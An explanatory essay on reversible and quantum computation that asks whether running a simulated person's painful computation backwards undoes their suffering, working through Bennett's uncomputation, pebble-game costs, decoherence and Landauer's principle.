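# Reversible computation and whether uncomputing a simulation undoes its suffering

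## The question and the ideas it rests on

Reversible computation can run backwards, because the machine's state at any step determines its state one step earlier. Engineers and physicists study it because a reversible machine could in principle run on almost no energy. It also raises a puzzle in the philosophy of mind and ethics about computers that simulate people.

A simulated person is a person whose mental life, if there is any, consists in a computer running a model of their brain or mind. Suppose a computer simulates a person in severe pain for ten minutes (the forward run). The operator then spends another ten minutes applying the inverse of every step, last step first, until the memory holds exactly what it held at the start (the backward run). The operator keeps no copy of anything that happened in between. Did anyone suffer? If so, did they suffer once or twice, and is it still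 true afterwards that they suffered?

In *Reversible Computation and Experience*, a post to the Extropians mailing list, an internet forum about future technology, Lee Corbin (2001) asked whether a conscious reversible computer would also be conscious while running backwards. Hal Finney (2001), in a reply under the same title, doubted that anyone could find out by asking the person. Davenport and Olum (2010), in *Are there Boltzmann brains in the vacuum?*, used a reversed computer to model a problem in cosmology, that of brains that might briefly appear in empty space. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson introduced the moral version in a 2014 talk, *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, where he wondered whether one could "untorture" a simulated victim.

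All of this matters morally only if running the right computation can produce experience. Computational functionalism, a popular but disputed view, holds that it can. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a survey of objections to digital consciousness, defines it as the view that computational organisation determines whether a system is conscious. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes it as probably the dominant view among computer scientists, but one that rests on several claims a critic can attack separately, including the claim that a computer can in principle compute whatever a brain does. Some functionalists also think the computation has to be analogue, which would rule out ordinary digital hardware.

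A more familiar objection is that a simulation is not the thing it simulates. Simulated water, for example, doesn't make anything wet. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) accepts this objection for a film of a brain or a lookup table with arbitrary labels, but argues that we can learn nothing from these examples about a machine that physically realises the causal organisation on which consciousness depends.

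People who reject functionalism outright can answer the ten-minute case at once, because they think there was no pain when the simulation ran forward and none when it ran back. The case is a puzzle for people who accept functionalism, or give it enough credence to worry, and functionalism alone does not solve it. The claim that the right program produces experience when it runs implies nothing about the same program running in reverse, or about a run with no net effect.

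### Computations as sequences of states

The memory of a digital computer at any moment is a long row of bits, each 0 or 1. The machine's state is all of that memory, together with the marker for which instruction comes next. A program is a rule that leads from each state to the next, and the forward run is a sequence s₀, s₁, s₂, …, s_N, where s₀ is the state before the simulation begins and s_N is the state at the end of the tenth minute. Whatever the simulated person feels or remembers, including how much it hurt a second ago, has its basis somewhere in these states. The backward run goes through the same states from s_N to s₀.

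For this to work, the computation must be logically reversible, meaning every state has exactly one possible predecessor. The instruction "add 3 to x" is reversible, since if x is 10 now, it was 7 before. "Set x to 0" is not, because x = 7 and x = 12 both lead to x = 0 and the new state doesn't show which came before. Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, describes logical irreversibility as two or more distinct states having a single successor.

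Ordinary programs contain many logically irreversible steps, but Bennett explains that a programmer can in principle rewrite any deterministic computation as a series of logically reversible steps, provided that the computation may keep a copy of its input. So if a deterministic program can simulate a person, a reversible program can too. Uncomputation, the procedure in the ten-minute case, applies the inverse of each step in reverse order until the machine is back in its starting state.

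Returning the memory to s₀ does not return the rest of the world to its earlier state. During the forward run, the processor warmed the air and some light left the room, and both effects remain. Each is a trace, which here means any physical difference, anywhere, between a world where the run took place and one where it did not. How traces form and whether an operator could avoid them are questions of quantum mechanics.

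### Superposition, unitary evolution and decoherence

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A quantum bit, or qubit, has a state that physicists write as α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. The numbers α and β, called amplitudes, may be negative or complex, and they satisfy |α|² + |β|² = 1. When neither is zero, the qubit is in a superposition of 0 and 1. Measuring it gives either 0, with probability |α|², or 1, with probability |β|². Larger systems obey the same rules, so a whole computer could in principle be in a superposition of having run a simulation and having stood idle.

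Amplitudes, unlike probabilities, can cancel. Aaronson's lecture notes, *Introduction to Quantum Information Science*, give the example of an operation that turns |0⟩ into (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and |1⟩ into (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. Applying it once to |0⟩ and then measuring gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. Applying it twice, with no measurement in between, always gives 0. The two routes to the outcome 1 have amplitudes +1/2 and −1/2, which sum to 0, while the two routes to the outcome 0 have amplitudes of +1/2 each, which sum to 1. This effect is called interference. Coin flips don't show it, because a second random flip never restores the certainty that the first one destroyed.

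An isolated system's state changes by unitary evolution, a linear transformation U that keeps the squared sizes of the amplitudes adding up to 1. A transformation that does this for every state must satisfy U†U = I, where U† is the conjugate transpose of U (rows and columns exchanged, and the sign of every imaginary part flipped) and I is the transformation that changes nothing. So U always has an inverse, U⁻¹ = U†, and unitary evolution never destroys information. Aaronson gives the example of a burnt book, whose text one could in principle recover from the smoke and ash. If the computer in the ten-minute case were perfectly isolated, the forward run would be some U, the backward run would be U⁻¹, and the two together would be U⁻¹U = I. Measurement seems to be an exception, because in the textbook account it permanently discards information. Physicists still disagree about how to reconcile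 measurement with unitary evolution.

Real computers are not isolated. Suppose that a system can be in state |s₁⟩ or |s₂⟩, and that its surroundings end up in |E₁⟩ in one case and in |E₂⟩ in the other. A system that starts in a superposition then becomes entangled with its surroundings, and the joint state is

α|s₁⟩|E₁⟩ + β|s₂⟩|E₂⟩.

Schlosshauer (2019), in *Quantum Decoherence*, calculates what someone who measures only the system would see. The interference term is now multiplied by ⟨E₂|E₁⟩, the overlap between the two states of the surroundings. This factor is 1 if the states are identical, which leaves interference complete, and 0 if a measurement could tell them apart perfectly, which eliminates interference.

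Decoherence is this spread of information about a system into its surroundings, which stops the system's alternatives from interfering. According to Schlosshauer, a difference "somewhere in the world" is enough, as long as someone could in principle read it, even if nobody does. It is also very fast. By the figures in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Role of Decoherence in Quantum Mechanics* (2003), a speck of dust 10⁻⁵ cm in radius, floating in air, loses interference between positions 10⁻¹² cm apart in about a nanosecond.

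Schlosshauer calls the resulting entanglement usually irreversible, but only "for all practical purposes". Davenport and Olum give the example of an electron that has scattered some background photons. In principle one could track down the photons and recover the interference pattern, though in practice no one could. The claim that the ten-minute run left no trace at all is demanding, because it requires every photon that carried information about the run to be back where it would have been if the run had not happened.

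### Four things that people call undoing

After the ten minutes, the operator might simply delete the files. The simulated person then no longer exists in the machine, and the information about the run passes into the surroundings, typically as heat. Deletion removes a record, but it doesn't relieve any pain the person felt during the run, just as shredding a patient's chart doesn't relieve the pain of an operation.

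Wiping the person's memory is a different act because the simulated person continues after the operator edits the state, but with no memory of the ten minutes. Something similar happens to human beings. Corbin's second message, *What we remember of our conscious experience* (2001), mentions midazolam, a sedative that keeps short-term memories from becoming permanent, to show that a person can have an experience without forming a lasting memory of it. If a patient on such a drug groans during a procedure and recalls nothing the next day, we would naturally say that it hurt and the patient forgot.

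The operator could also restore a checkpoint, a stored copy of the simulation's full state at one moment, here s₀. Simulation engineers do this routinely. Mazzucchi (2026), in *Grid Checkpointing*, describes programs that run before all their inputs have arrived and roll back to a saved state when a late message shows that they went wrong. In a 1997 post that Corbin quotes, Finney imagined a brain simulation built on such software. Parts of the brain would compute ahead by guessing their incoming signals, and the software would discard the results of wrong guesses. The simulated person would sincerely deny having felt anything odd. But the discarded states were brain states too, and Finney saw reason to think that, if brain states give rise to experience, the denial would be mistaken.

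Restoring a checkpoint replaces s_N directly with s₀. This is also logically irreversible, because the overwriting would produce s₀ from any final state. The information about the ten minutes therefore ends up outside the memory, as it does after a deletion.

Uncomputation leaves the memory with the same contents as a restored checkpoint, but it gets there by going back through s_N₋₁, s_N₋₂ and every other state on the list. Simulation software has a version of this. Mazzucchi describes "reverse events" that undo ordinary events one at a time, and notes that an instruction which overwrites a value has no straightforward inverse, so the software has to save the old value. Because uncomputation discards no information, it is the only one of these procedures that could, even in principle, leave no trace. It is also the only one that takes the machine through all the painful states again. These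 two facts favor opposite conclusions about the ten minutes.

### Four answers

One possible view, the no-experience claim, is that a perfectly uncomputed run never contained any experience. The forward and backward runs together amount to I, the transformation that changes nothing. On this view, a computation with no net physical effect was never anyone's pain.

Another possibility is that the suffering occurred once, for ten minutes during the forward run, and that the backward run cleared the memory without changing the fact that the suffering had happened.

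The suffering may also have occurred twice. The backward run goes through the same states that made the forward run painful, and if suffering depends only on being in those states, their order should make no difference. An operator who believes this and wants to spare the simulated person should switch the machine off at minute ten, because uncomputing would double the harm.

The remaining answer, the cancellation claim, is that the run did contain suffering, but later uncomputation or erasure made it so that the suffering never happened.

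If the backward run also takes ten minutes, the answers give these totals for the pain up to each moment:

| Answer | Pain so far, as of minute 10 | Pain so far, as of minute 20 |
|---|---|---|
| No experience occurred | none | none |
| It occurred once and stands | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| It occurred twice | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
| It occurred and was cancelled | 10 minutes | none |

One can also reject the question. Finney's first reaction, which Corbin quotes, was that one should "un-ask" it. Davenport and Olum say that in normal circumstances, asking whether a reversed computation took place makes no more sense than asking which slit an electron went through, but they then describe a case in which the answer seems to matter.

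The no-experience claim and the cancellation claim are easy to confuse because both imply that, at minute 20, nobody has suffered. They disagree about minute 10. According to the cancellation claim, a victim has by then been in pain for ten minutes, and the operator who starts the backward run rescues that person by removing the pain from the past. According to the no-experience claim, there is no victim to rescue, provided that the uncomputation will be perfect. The operator at minute 10 may not know whether it will be, and so may not know whether anyone has suffered, but on this claim the answer never changes. On the cancellation claim it does change, because the same ten minutes contained pain at one time and did not contain it later. A defender of the no-experience claim therefore has to explain which physical processes are conscious, while a defender of the cancellation claim has to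 explain how anything done at minute 20 could alter what had already happened by minute 10.

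## How a computation is run backwards

The backward run in the ten-minute case needs a program in which every step has an inverse. Ordinary programs contain many steps that don't, such as "set x to 0", which leaves the same result whatever x was before. Jumps within a program cause the same problem. Bennett (1973) points out in *Logical Reversibility of Computation* that several parts of a program can often pass control to the same instruction, and the machine's state then doesn't show which of them did.

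### From the AND gate to the Toffoli gate

Different pasts can also lead to the same state inside the hardware. Engineers build processors out of logic gates, small circuits that mostly turn two bits into one. An AND gate outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. If the output is 1, we can work out the inputs, but an output of 0 could have come from 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0.

Toffoli (1980), in *Reversible Computing*, avoided this problem by embedding AND in a gate with three inputs, a, b and c, and three outputs, now called the Toffoli gate. The gate leaves a and b unchanged and replaces c with c ⊕ ab. Here ab is the AND of a and b, and ⊕ is "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

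| Inputs a, b, c | Outputs a, b, c ⊕ ab |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |

All eight outputs are different, so each one determines its inputs. The gate flips c only when a and b are both 1, so applying it a second time restores the original bits. If c starts at 0, the third output is a AND b. If c starts at 1, the third output is a NAND b. Engineers can build any logic circuit from NAND gates alone, so they can also build any circuit from Toffoli gates. This takes extra wiring, because each gate needs a constant on its third input and outputs copies of a and b that later steps may not need. Toffoli called these leftovers garbage.

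A simpler gate, the controlled-NOT (CNOT), turns the pair (x, c) into (x, c ⊕ x). If c is 0, the result is two copies of x. If c is already a copy of x, the result is x and 0, because x ⊕ x = 0. The gate can therefore make a copy of x or remove one, as long as the original is still there.

### Saving a history and clearing it

An easy way to make any program reversible is to have the machine keep a history of everything it would otherwise lose. For example, "set x to 0" becomes "swap x with a blank cell in the history". Bennett credits the physicist Rolf Landauer with the objection that the history fills up and someone eventually has to erase it, which is the kind of irreversible, heat-producing step the designer wanted to avoid.

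Bennett solved this by having the machine clear its own history. He described the method for a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to numbered rules. His version has a working tape, a history tape and an output tape, and it runs in three stages.

1. The machine carries out the original program on the working tape and writes the number of each rule it applies on the history tape. The present state and the latest number together determine the previous state.
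2. It stops recording and copies the output onto the blank output tape. Copying onto blank tape is already reversible, so this adds nothing to the history.
3. It applies the inverse of every step from the first stage, last step first. At each step it reads the latest number in the history, undoes that rule and blanks the number.

At the end, the working tape holds the original input again, the history tape is blank, and the output tape holds the result. The copy made in the second stage is necessary because the backward run erases the original output. In later slides, Bennett compares the method to crossing a river by laying down stepping stones and then taking them up again.

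Suppose an operator uses this method to ask a simulated person "Does it hurt?" and wants to keep only the answer. The starting state s₀ contains the person and the question. During the forward run, the simulated person hears the question, thinks about it and replies. If the reply is yes, the program represents it by a 1 in the final state. A single CNOT gate copies that 1 into a separate answer bit before the backward run begins.

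| Moment | Work area | History area | Answer bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | the person before the question | blank | 0 |
| After the forward run | the person after replying | full record | 0 |
| After copying | the person after replying | full record | 1 |
| After the backward run | the person before the question | blank | 1 |

At the end, the memory contains the simulated person as they were before hearing the question, along with their answer to it.

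The machine has to keep s₀ because many other people would also have answered yes. If it ended with only the 1, all of their starting states would have merged, just as the inputs of an AND gate do. Bennett gives a longer, seven-stage procedure that also removes the input, but it works only when the output determines the input, and a single yes or no contains far too little information for that.

The output can be larger than one bit. In *Negentropy Overrated?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor imagines a simulated civilisation of a googol (10¹⁰⁰) people that spends a googol googol years producing a one-terabyte document. A reversible computer could copy out the document and then uncompute the civilisation.

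The extra time is modest. If the original program takes n steps and its output is l symbols long, Bennett's machine takes 4n + 4l + 5 steps. The n is multiplied by 4 because his machine splits each original step into two, then runs them all once forward and once backward.

Bennett (1982), in *The Thermodynamics of Computation*, stresses, however, that the clearing stage can remove only the garbage that its own forward run produced. If a stray particle flips one bit in the history just before the backward run, the machine will go back through a different sequence of states and not return to s₀. One participant in *Negentropy Overrated?* raises this as an objection to running large computers backwards, and another replies that ordinary error correction would handle it, though it would produce some waste heat.

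### Why quantum computers have to do this

A program on an ordinary computer can simply discard its temporary values. On a quantum computer this may spoil the result, because, as Yang and Yuan (2026), in *MBUndo*, explain, a temporary value is entangled with the data from which the program computed it. If the data are in a superposition of different values x with amplitudes α_x, then computing f(x) produces the state

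Σ α_x |x⟩|f(x)⟩,

whereas the rest of the algorithm usually needs

Σ α_x |x⟩|0⟩.

The interference example from Aaronson's lecture notes shows what goes wrong. Applying a certain operation (the Hadamard gate) twice to |0⟩ always gives 0, because the two routes to the outcome 1 cancel. Now let a CNOT gate copy the qubit onto a second qubit between the two applications. The state in the middle is then (|0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩)/√2, and the second Hadamard gate turns it into

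(|0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|0⟩ + |0⟩|1⟩ − |1⟩|1⟩)/2.

The two routes to the outcome 1 now end in different states, |1⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩|1⟩, so they can't cancel, and a measurement of the original qubit gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. The leftover copy has the same effect as decoherence, even though it stays in the machine. If the program applies the CNOT gate again before the second Hadamard gate, the copy returns to 0 and the interference comes back.

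*Understanding Quantum Information and Computation* (2025) describes the standard remedy, which is Bennett's 1973 method with quantum gates. The program copies the output with CNOT gates and then runs the circuit in reverse. Shor's algorithm, which could break widely used forms of encryption, depends on this method. According to *End-to-end compilable implementation of quantum elliptic curve logarithm in Qrisp* (2025), the program has to uncompute every temporary value because the algorithm's speed comes from interference between branches. If a quantum algorithm used a simulated person as a subroutine, the program would therefore routinely have to uncompute the person to get the right result.

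A program can sometimes clear a value without running the whole computation backwards. Yang and Yuan estimate that ordinary uncomputation takes up to half the resources of a typical quantum circuit, and they describe an alternative that uses measurement and takes fewer. The program applies a Hadamard gate to the qubit that holds f(x) and then measures it. The result is 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever f(x) was. After a 0, nothing more is needed. After a 1, every |x⟩ for which f(x) = 1 has gained a minus sign, which the program must correct. The crudest way to do this is to compute f again. If f(x) were a simulated person's answer to question x, the machine could clear the answer half the time without simulating the person again.

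### Saving memory by recomputing

The 1973 method needs a lot of memory, because a run of n steps leaves n records in the history. Bennett also suggested in 1973 that the run could be split into segments. The machine would run one segment while recording a history, copy the final state as a checkpoint, run the segment backward to clear the history, and reuse the blank space for the next segment. In 1989 he developed this into a method that also keeps the number of checkpoints small, by removing them and recomputing them when the machine needs them again.

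Each operation in the 1989 method works on one segment. To make checkpoint i, the machine starts from checkpoint i − 1, runs the segment forward, copies the result into blank memory with CNOT gates and runs the segment backward. To remove checkpoint i, it repeats these steps from checkpoint i − 1, but the CNOT gates now act on the existing checkpoint and turn it into zeros.

Computer scientists study this as a game played with pebbles on a row of squares. A pebble on square i represents checkpoint i. The player may place or remove a pebble on square i only if square i − 1 has one (square 1 is always available), and the aim is to finish with a single pebble, on the last square. With four squares, Bennett's method takes nine moves: place 1, place 2, remove 1, place 3, place 4, remove 3, place 1, remove 2, remove 1.

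For longer runs, the method splits the run in half. It computes the first half and saves a checkpoint at the midpoint, computes the second half from there, and then removes the checkpoint by reversing the computation of the first half. Computing 2ⁿ segments therefore takes three computations of 2ⁿ⁻¹ segments each. Since one segment takes one operation, 2ⁿ segments take 3ⁿ operations.

Let mₙ be the number of operations that make a checkpoint and rₙ the number that remove one. A crossing performed in reverse swaps the two kinds, so

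mₙ = 2mₙ₋₁ + rₙ₋₁ and rₙ = 2rₙ₋₁ + mₙ₋₁.

Subtracting gives mₙ − rₙ = mₙ₋₁ − rₙ₋₁, so the difference is the same for every n. It equals 1 because a single segment has m₀ = 1 and r₀ = 0. Combined with mₙ + rₙ = 3ⁿ, this gives mₙ = (3ⁿ + 1)/2 and rₙ = (3ⁿ − 1)/2.

For n = 10, the machine performs 59,049 operations to cover 1,024 segments, making 29,525 checkpoints and removing 29,524. At every level, the method crosses the first half twice and the second half once, so it processes the first segment 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times and the last segment once. If the ten-minute simulation had 1,024 segments of about 0.6 seconds, the machine would run the first 0.6 seconds 1,024 times forward and 1,024 times backward. These repeated passes may or may not multiply any pain in it. At the original speed, the forward passes across all segments would take about 9.6 hours.

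The published results agree with these figures. In *Reversible Simulation of Irreversible Computation by Pebble Games*, Li, Tromp and Vitányi generalize the method from two parts per level to k. Their version covers kⁿ segments in (2k − 1)ⁿ operations, with at most n(k − 1) + 1 checkpoints in memory at once. *Relativized Separation of Reversible and Irreversible Space-Time Complexity Classes* (2017) gives the same operation count. *Negentropy Overrated?* works through an example that applies a function 128 times in a row and gives the total as "about 2100 steps". The exact number is 3⁷ = 2,187.

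The general formula shows how strongly the amount of repetition depends on the available memory. These are four ways of covering the same 1,024 segments:

| Division of the run | Operations | Checkpoints held at once | Times the first segment is processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 parts, 10 levels | 59,049 | 11 | 1,024 |
| 4 parts, 5 levels | 16,807 | 16 | 32 |
| 32 parts, 2 levels | 3,969 | 63 | 4 |
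| 1,024 parts, 1 level | 2,047 | 1,024 | 2 |

Li and colleagues proved that no strategy in the pebble game can cover as many segments as the halving method with fewer checkpoints, but other strategies are faster with the same memory. Knill (1995), in *An Analysis of Bennett's Pebble Game*, worked out the exact minimum number of moves. For 8 segments it is 25, compared with 27 for the halving method, and for 64 segments it is 531, compared with 729. One more checkpoint reduces the 64-segment minimum from 531 to 369. Yokoyama (2026), in *The Exact Growth Rate of Space-Optimal Reversible Pebbling on Chains*, showed that when memory is as small as possible, doubling the length of a long run multiplies the minimum number of operations by about 2.517, compared with 3 for the halving method.

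All these counts are for procedures that leave the final state in memory. If the operator later decides to remove that too, the machine has to run the whole procedure in reverse, which brings the total for 1,024 segments to 118,098 operations. An operator who intends from the start to keep nothing, or only an answer bit, can avoid the doubling. In the halving method, the first 29,524 operations set up the checkpoints from which the machine can reach the final state, the next one makes the final state, and the remaining 29,524 remove the other checkpoints. Removing the final state before the others adds one operation, for a total of 59,050. Yokoyama proves in general that the shortest play that ends with an empty row takes exactly twice as many moves as the shortest play that reaches the last square with other pebbles still on the row.

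A simulation of a person might not need all these repetitions. Bennett noted in 1982 that many computations, including the numerical solution of differential equations, have reversible versions that take no extra time or memory, and neuroscientists commonly model neurons with differential equations. A game programmer in *Negentropy Overrated?* proposes a reversible brain simulator that resembles a Feistel network, a cryptographic design. Yang and Yuan describe one round of such a network as replacing a pair of values (y, t) with (t ⊕ F, y), where the machine computes F from y. The step can be reversed however complicated F is, because it keeps y, which the machine can use to compute F again and cancel it. The programmer's simulator could run a person backwards from little more than a log of their original sensory input. It could go through the ten minutes once forward and once backward, as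 in the original case.

### A computer that drifts

In all of these methods, the machine is always running in a definite direction. Bennett also described computers that wander back and forth, which he arrived at by asking how a physical machine could compute with almost no loss of energy. One proposal, by Edward Fredkin and Toffoli, used perfectly elastic balls that bounce off one another and off fixed walls, with the presence or absence of a ball standing for 1 or 0. Bennett objected that each collision between balls roughly doubles any error in their paths, so even errors as small as one part in 10¹⁵ would make the paths unpredictable after a few dozen collisions. His alternative, the Brownian computer, uses random thermal motion instead of trying to keep it out.

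One design for a reversible computer is a Turing machine made of rigid, frictionless, loosely fitting clockwork. Heat keeps every part jiggling, but the parts interlock so that none can move far except to carry out the next step of the computation or undo the last one. A rotating camshaft, with tunnels cut in it to match the program's rules, guides the arm that reads and writes the tape. To read a bit, the arm drifts into one of two paths, and a knob that represents the bit blocks the wrong one. If the arm enters the blocked path, it jiggles until it happens to leave and enter the other. A weak spring makes the camshaft turn forward slightly more often than backward.

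RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies genes from DNA into RNA in living cells, works similarly. It adds one chemical unit at a time to the growing copy, and sometimes removes a unit and moves back. Bennett calculates that if its raw materials were 10 per cent more concentrated than the level at which the two directions balance, the enzyme would take 11 steps forward for every 10 back. The backward steps are not copying errors, because later forward steps make up for them.

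A simulation that drifted forward at the same rate would take 21 steps for every step of net progress. On average it would pass from each state to the next 11 times and return 10 times. The machine would keep uncomputing short stretches of the ten minutes and computing them again, so there would be no separate forward and backward runs. With no forward push, Bennett estimates that a computation of n steps would need about n² steps before it briefly reached its final state.

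The program has to be logically reversible here too. A machine running an ordinary program could drift backward into a state that leads to the present one but never occurred in the forward run. Such states typically outnumber the real past states by hundreds of orders of magnitude, and a weakly driven machine would spend nearly all of its time in them. In a reversible program each state has only one predecessor, so the machine stays on the original path however far back it drifts. A weakly driven machine that reaches its final state soon drifts out again and spends most of its time in the last few states before it. To keep the machine in the final state, the designer has to make the last step release some extra energy.

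## What removing every trace of a run would take

Deleting the files of the ten-minute run, or restoring a checkpoint over them, clears the memory but does not destroy the information that was in it. The computer and its surroundings together evolve reversibly, so when an instruction such as "set x to 0" erases the old value of x in the memory, the information about that value must remain somewhere else, in the vibrations of the metal, the motion of the air inside the case or stray photons.

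Bennett states this in terms of entropy, which measures how many states a system might be in. When the entropy of the bits falls, the entropy of the rest of the machine and its surroundings must rise by at least as much. This is Landauer's principle, which Landauer proposed in 1961. Entropy is k times the logarithm of the number of equally likely states, and a bit has two, so erasing one bit's worth of information usually gives off an amount of heat of at least

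E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature of the surroundings. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Erasing a memory of 10¹⁵ bits (125 terabytes) would release at least three millionths of a joule.

*Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (Frank, 2019) reports that several laboratory experiments have confirmed the principle. Frank attributes the rise in entropy to the loss of correlations. A computed bit is correlated with the bits the program computed it from. Once it has left the memory as heat, random molecular motion keeps scrambling it, and nobody can follow that motion closely enough to recover the correlation. Frank describes this as a loss from the point of view of observers who cannot predict the surroundings in detail.

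The philosopher of science Norton (2025) rejects explanations of this kind in *The Simply Uninformed Thermodynamics of Erasure*. He thinks that talk of information has been a distraction, and that most of the entropy produced by molecular-scale erasure comes from suppressing random thermal fluctuations. But he too distinguishes strong erasure, which leaves the surroundings in the same state whatever the data were, from weak erasure, which does not. After a weak erasure, he writes, the data have "not been erased but merely relocated". His example is a single gas molecule trapped in the left or right half of a cylinder. If someone turns the cylinder 90 degrees, the molecule's horizontal position no longer shows where it started, but its vertical position does.

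Even strong erasure leaves a trace in the exact states of the molecules, which still differ according to what the data were. Norton shows that strong erasure is possible only if one counts microscopic states as the same when they share temperature, pressure and other large-scale properties.

Restoring a checkpoint on today's computers therefore doesn't physically undo any of the forward run. It is another irreversible operation, and it adds its own heat to the heat that run gave off.

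### Where the heat goes

Much of the heat eventually leaves the planet. In his talk *Quantum Information, the Ambiguity of the Past*, Bennett (2009) estimated that each square metre of the Earth sends about 10³⁰ bits into space every year as thermal radiation. Newly formed rock can store about a hundred-millionth as much, 10²² bits per square metre per year, for geological times. He showed a photograph of raindrop craters in a dry river bed in Las Vegas in 1965. Another rain washed the craters away a few days later, and he suggested that without the photograph there might be no record on Earth of where those drops fell.

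The radiation travels at the speed of light, so no one can catch up with it. Bennett considered whether something could send it back instead. A reflector in the right place could return an old television broadcast, but recovering an event from fully scrambled heat would require returning so much radiation that the Earth would badly overheat. Partial recovery would not help much, because if more than half the qubits of a thoroughly scrambled system have escaped, the remaining ones look almost completely random. The expansion of the universe will eventually put the radiation out of reach.

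Bennett calls information "classical but escaped" when it still exists in the universe but nobody on Earth can recover it. The information in a deleted simulation's heat fits this description once the heat has radiated away. The operator can no longer find any trace of the run, but the world still differs from one where it never took place.

### What reversible chips can do so far

A chip that never erased anything would avoid the energy loss that Landauer's principle requires for erasure. Frank now works at Vaire Computing, a London company that has built a test chip of this kind called Ice River. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that in an August 2025 test, Ice River used around 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation.

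The Ice River chip combines two techniques. Its logic is reversible, so it can uncompute a result and get the original bits back. It also uses adiabatic computing, which means it raises and lowers its voltages gradually. An ordinary chip switches voltages abruptly and turns the energy into heat, while Ice River returns some of the energy to a power supply on the chip for the next operation. The gradual changes make the chip slower.

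Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives energy-recovery factors of 1.77 for an array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, a circuit that adds numbers, at a data frequency of 500 megahertz. If the factor is the energy a conventional circuit would use divided by the energy this one used, 1.41 means a saving of 29 per cent, in line with the figure in Science News. The press also reported a saving of 50 per cent, but Clarke explains in *Vaire tips 'reversible computing' circuit that recycles 50% of energy* that this figure came from simulations done before the chip arrived. In April 2026, Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* still described the company's chips as proof of concept.

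A chip that saves 30 per cent of its energy still turns the other 70 per cent into heat. In *The ultimate physical limits to reversibility* (2016), Garner and Vedral estimated that computers of the time produced at least five or six orders of magnitude more heat than Landauer's minimum, and a 30 per cent saving barely narrows that gap.

The backward run also doesn't remove the heat released by the forward run. An operator could return the memory of such a chip to s₀, but both runs would have warmed the room. In conventional circuits the heat also depends on the data, because a circuit uses more energy when a bit changes than when it doesn't. The heat would therefore contain some information about what the simulation computed. Bennett's idealised machines can make the energy lost per step arbitrarily small, but only by running ever more slowly.

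### Traces of content and traces of occurrence

Suppose the hardware were perfect and gave off no heat. After the backward run, the memory would contain s₀ again, but the clock on the wall would have moved forward twenty minutes, the power supply would have done some work, and the operator would remember starting the program. These are traces of occurrence, which show that the run happened and would be the same whatever the simulated person went through. A trace of content depends on what happened during the run. One example is the answer bit an operator copies out before uncomputing a simulated person who has just replied to "Does it hurt?"

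If the program is deterministic and receives no input from outside, s₀ determines everything that happens in the run. The stored s₀ is not a trace, because it would be in the memory whether or not anyone had started the program. But even after uncomputation has cleared the machine of everything the run produced, anyone who has s₀ and the program, and who learns from the clock that the machine ran for ten minutes, can work out every state the simulated person passed through. The surest way would be to run the simulation again, with whatever pain that involves.

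The two kinds of trace have different effects when the computation involves a superposition. Zurek (2018), in *Quantum Reversibility is Relative, Or Do Quantum Measurements Reset Initial Conditions?*, first considers a classical measurement. An observer can measure something, copy the result into a separate memory and then reverse the measurement exactly, keeping the copy. In quantum mechanics this generally fails. Let a simulated person look at a qubit in the state α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. The joint state becomes

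α|0⟩|saw 0⟩ + β|1⟩|saw 1⟩.

If someone copies the result into a record and then uncomputes the person, the person returns to their earlier state, which we can write as |ready⟩, but the qubit does not. The whole is now in the state

(α|0⟩|record 0⟩ + β|1⟩|record 1⟩)|ready⟩,

in which the qubit is entangled with the record and can no longer show interference. The reversal would have worked if the qubit had been definitely 0 or definitely 1 at the start.

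Zurek also describes a friend who confirms that the observer knows the result but does not find out what it is. The friend can still undo the measurement. This works because the friend's record, "the person has seen it", is the same in both parts of the superposition:

(α|0⟩|saw 0⟩ + β|1⟩|saw 1⟩)|seen⟩.

Uncomputing the person now gives (α|0⟩ + β|1⟩)|ready⟩|seen⟩. The qubit and the person are exactly as they were, even though the friend knows that an observation took place. The reversal would be incomplete here if any record of the result remained.

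### A run that leaves neither

To leave no trace of occurrence either, nothing outside the machine may depend on whether the run took place. That rules out an operator who decides to start it, since the decision alters the operator's brain. A quantum computer could let a control qubit determine it instead. The program prepares this qubit in the state (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and runs the simulation only if the qubit is 1. Partway through, at step t, the state is

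(|0⟩|s₀⟩ + |1⟩|s_t⟩)/√2.

The control qubit acts inside the gates, so the operator's equipment sends the machine the same sequence of signals in both cases, and the clock, the power supply and the operator's notes need not differ. After the backward run, the memory is in s₀ in both parts of the superposition, and the control qubit is back in (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2.

One can test for leftover traces by applying a Hadamard gate to the control qubit and measuring it. Let |E_idle⟩ and |E_run⟩ be the states in which the two alternatives leave the surroundings. The probability of getting 1 is

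(1 − Re⟨E_idle|E_run⟩)/2,

where Re means the real part. With no trace at all, the two states are identical and the result is always 0. If a single photon ends up in a perfectly distinguishable state because the simulation ran, the overlap is 0 and the result is 1 half the time. The operator would have to repeat the experiment many times to tell these cases apart, since a single 0 fits both.

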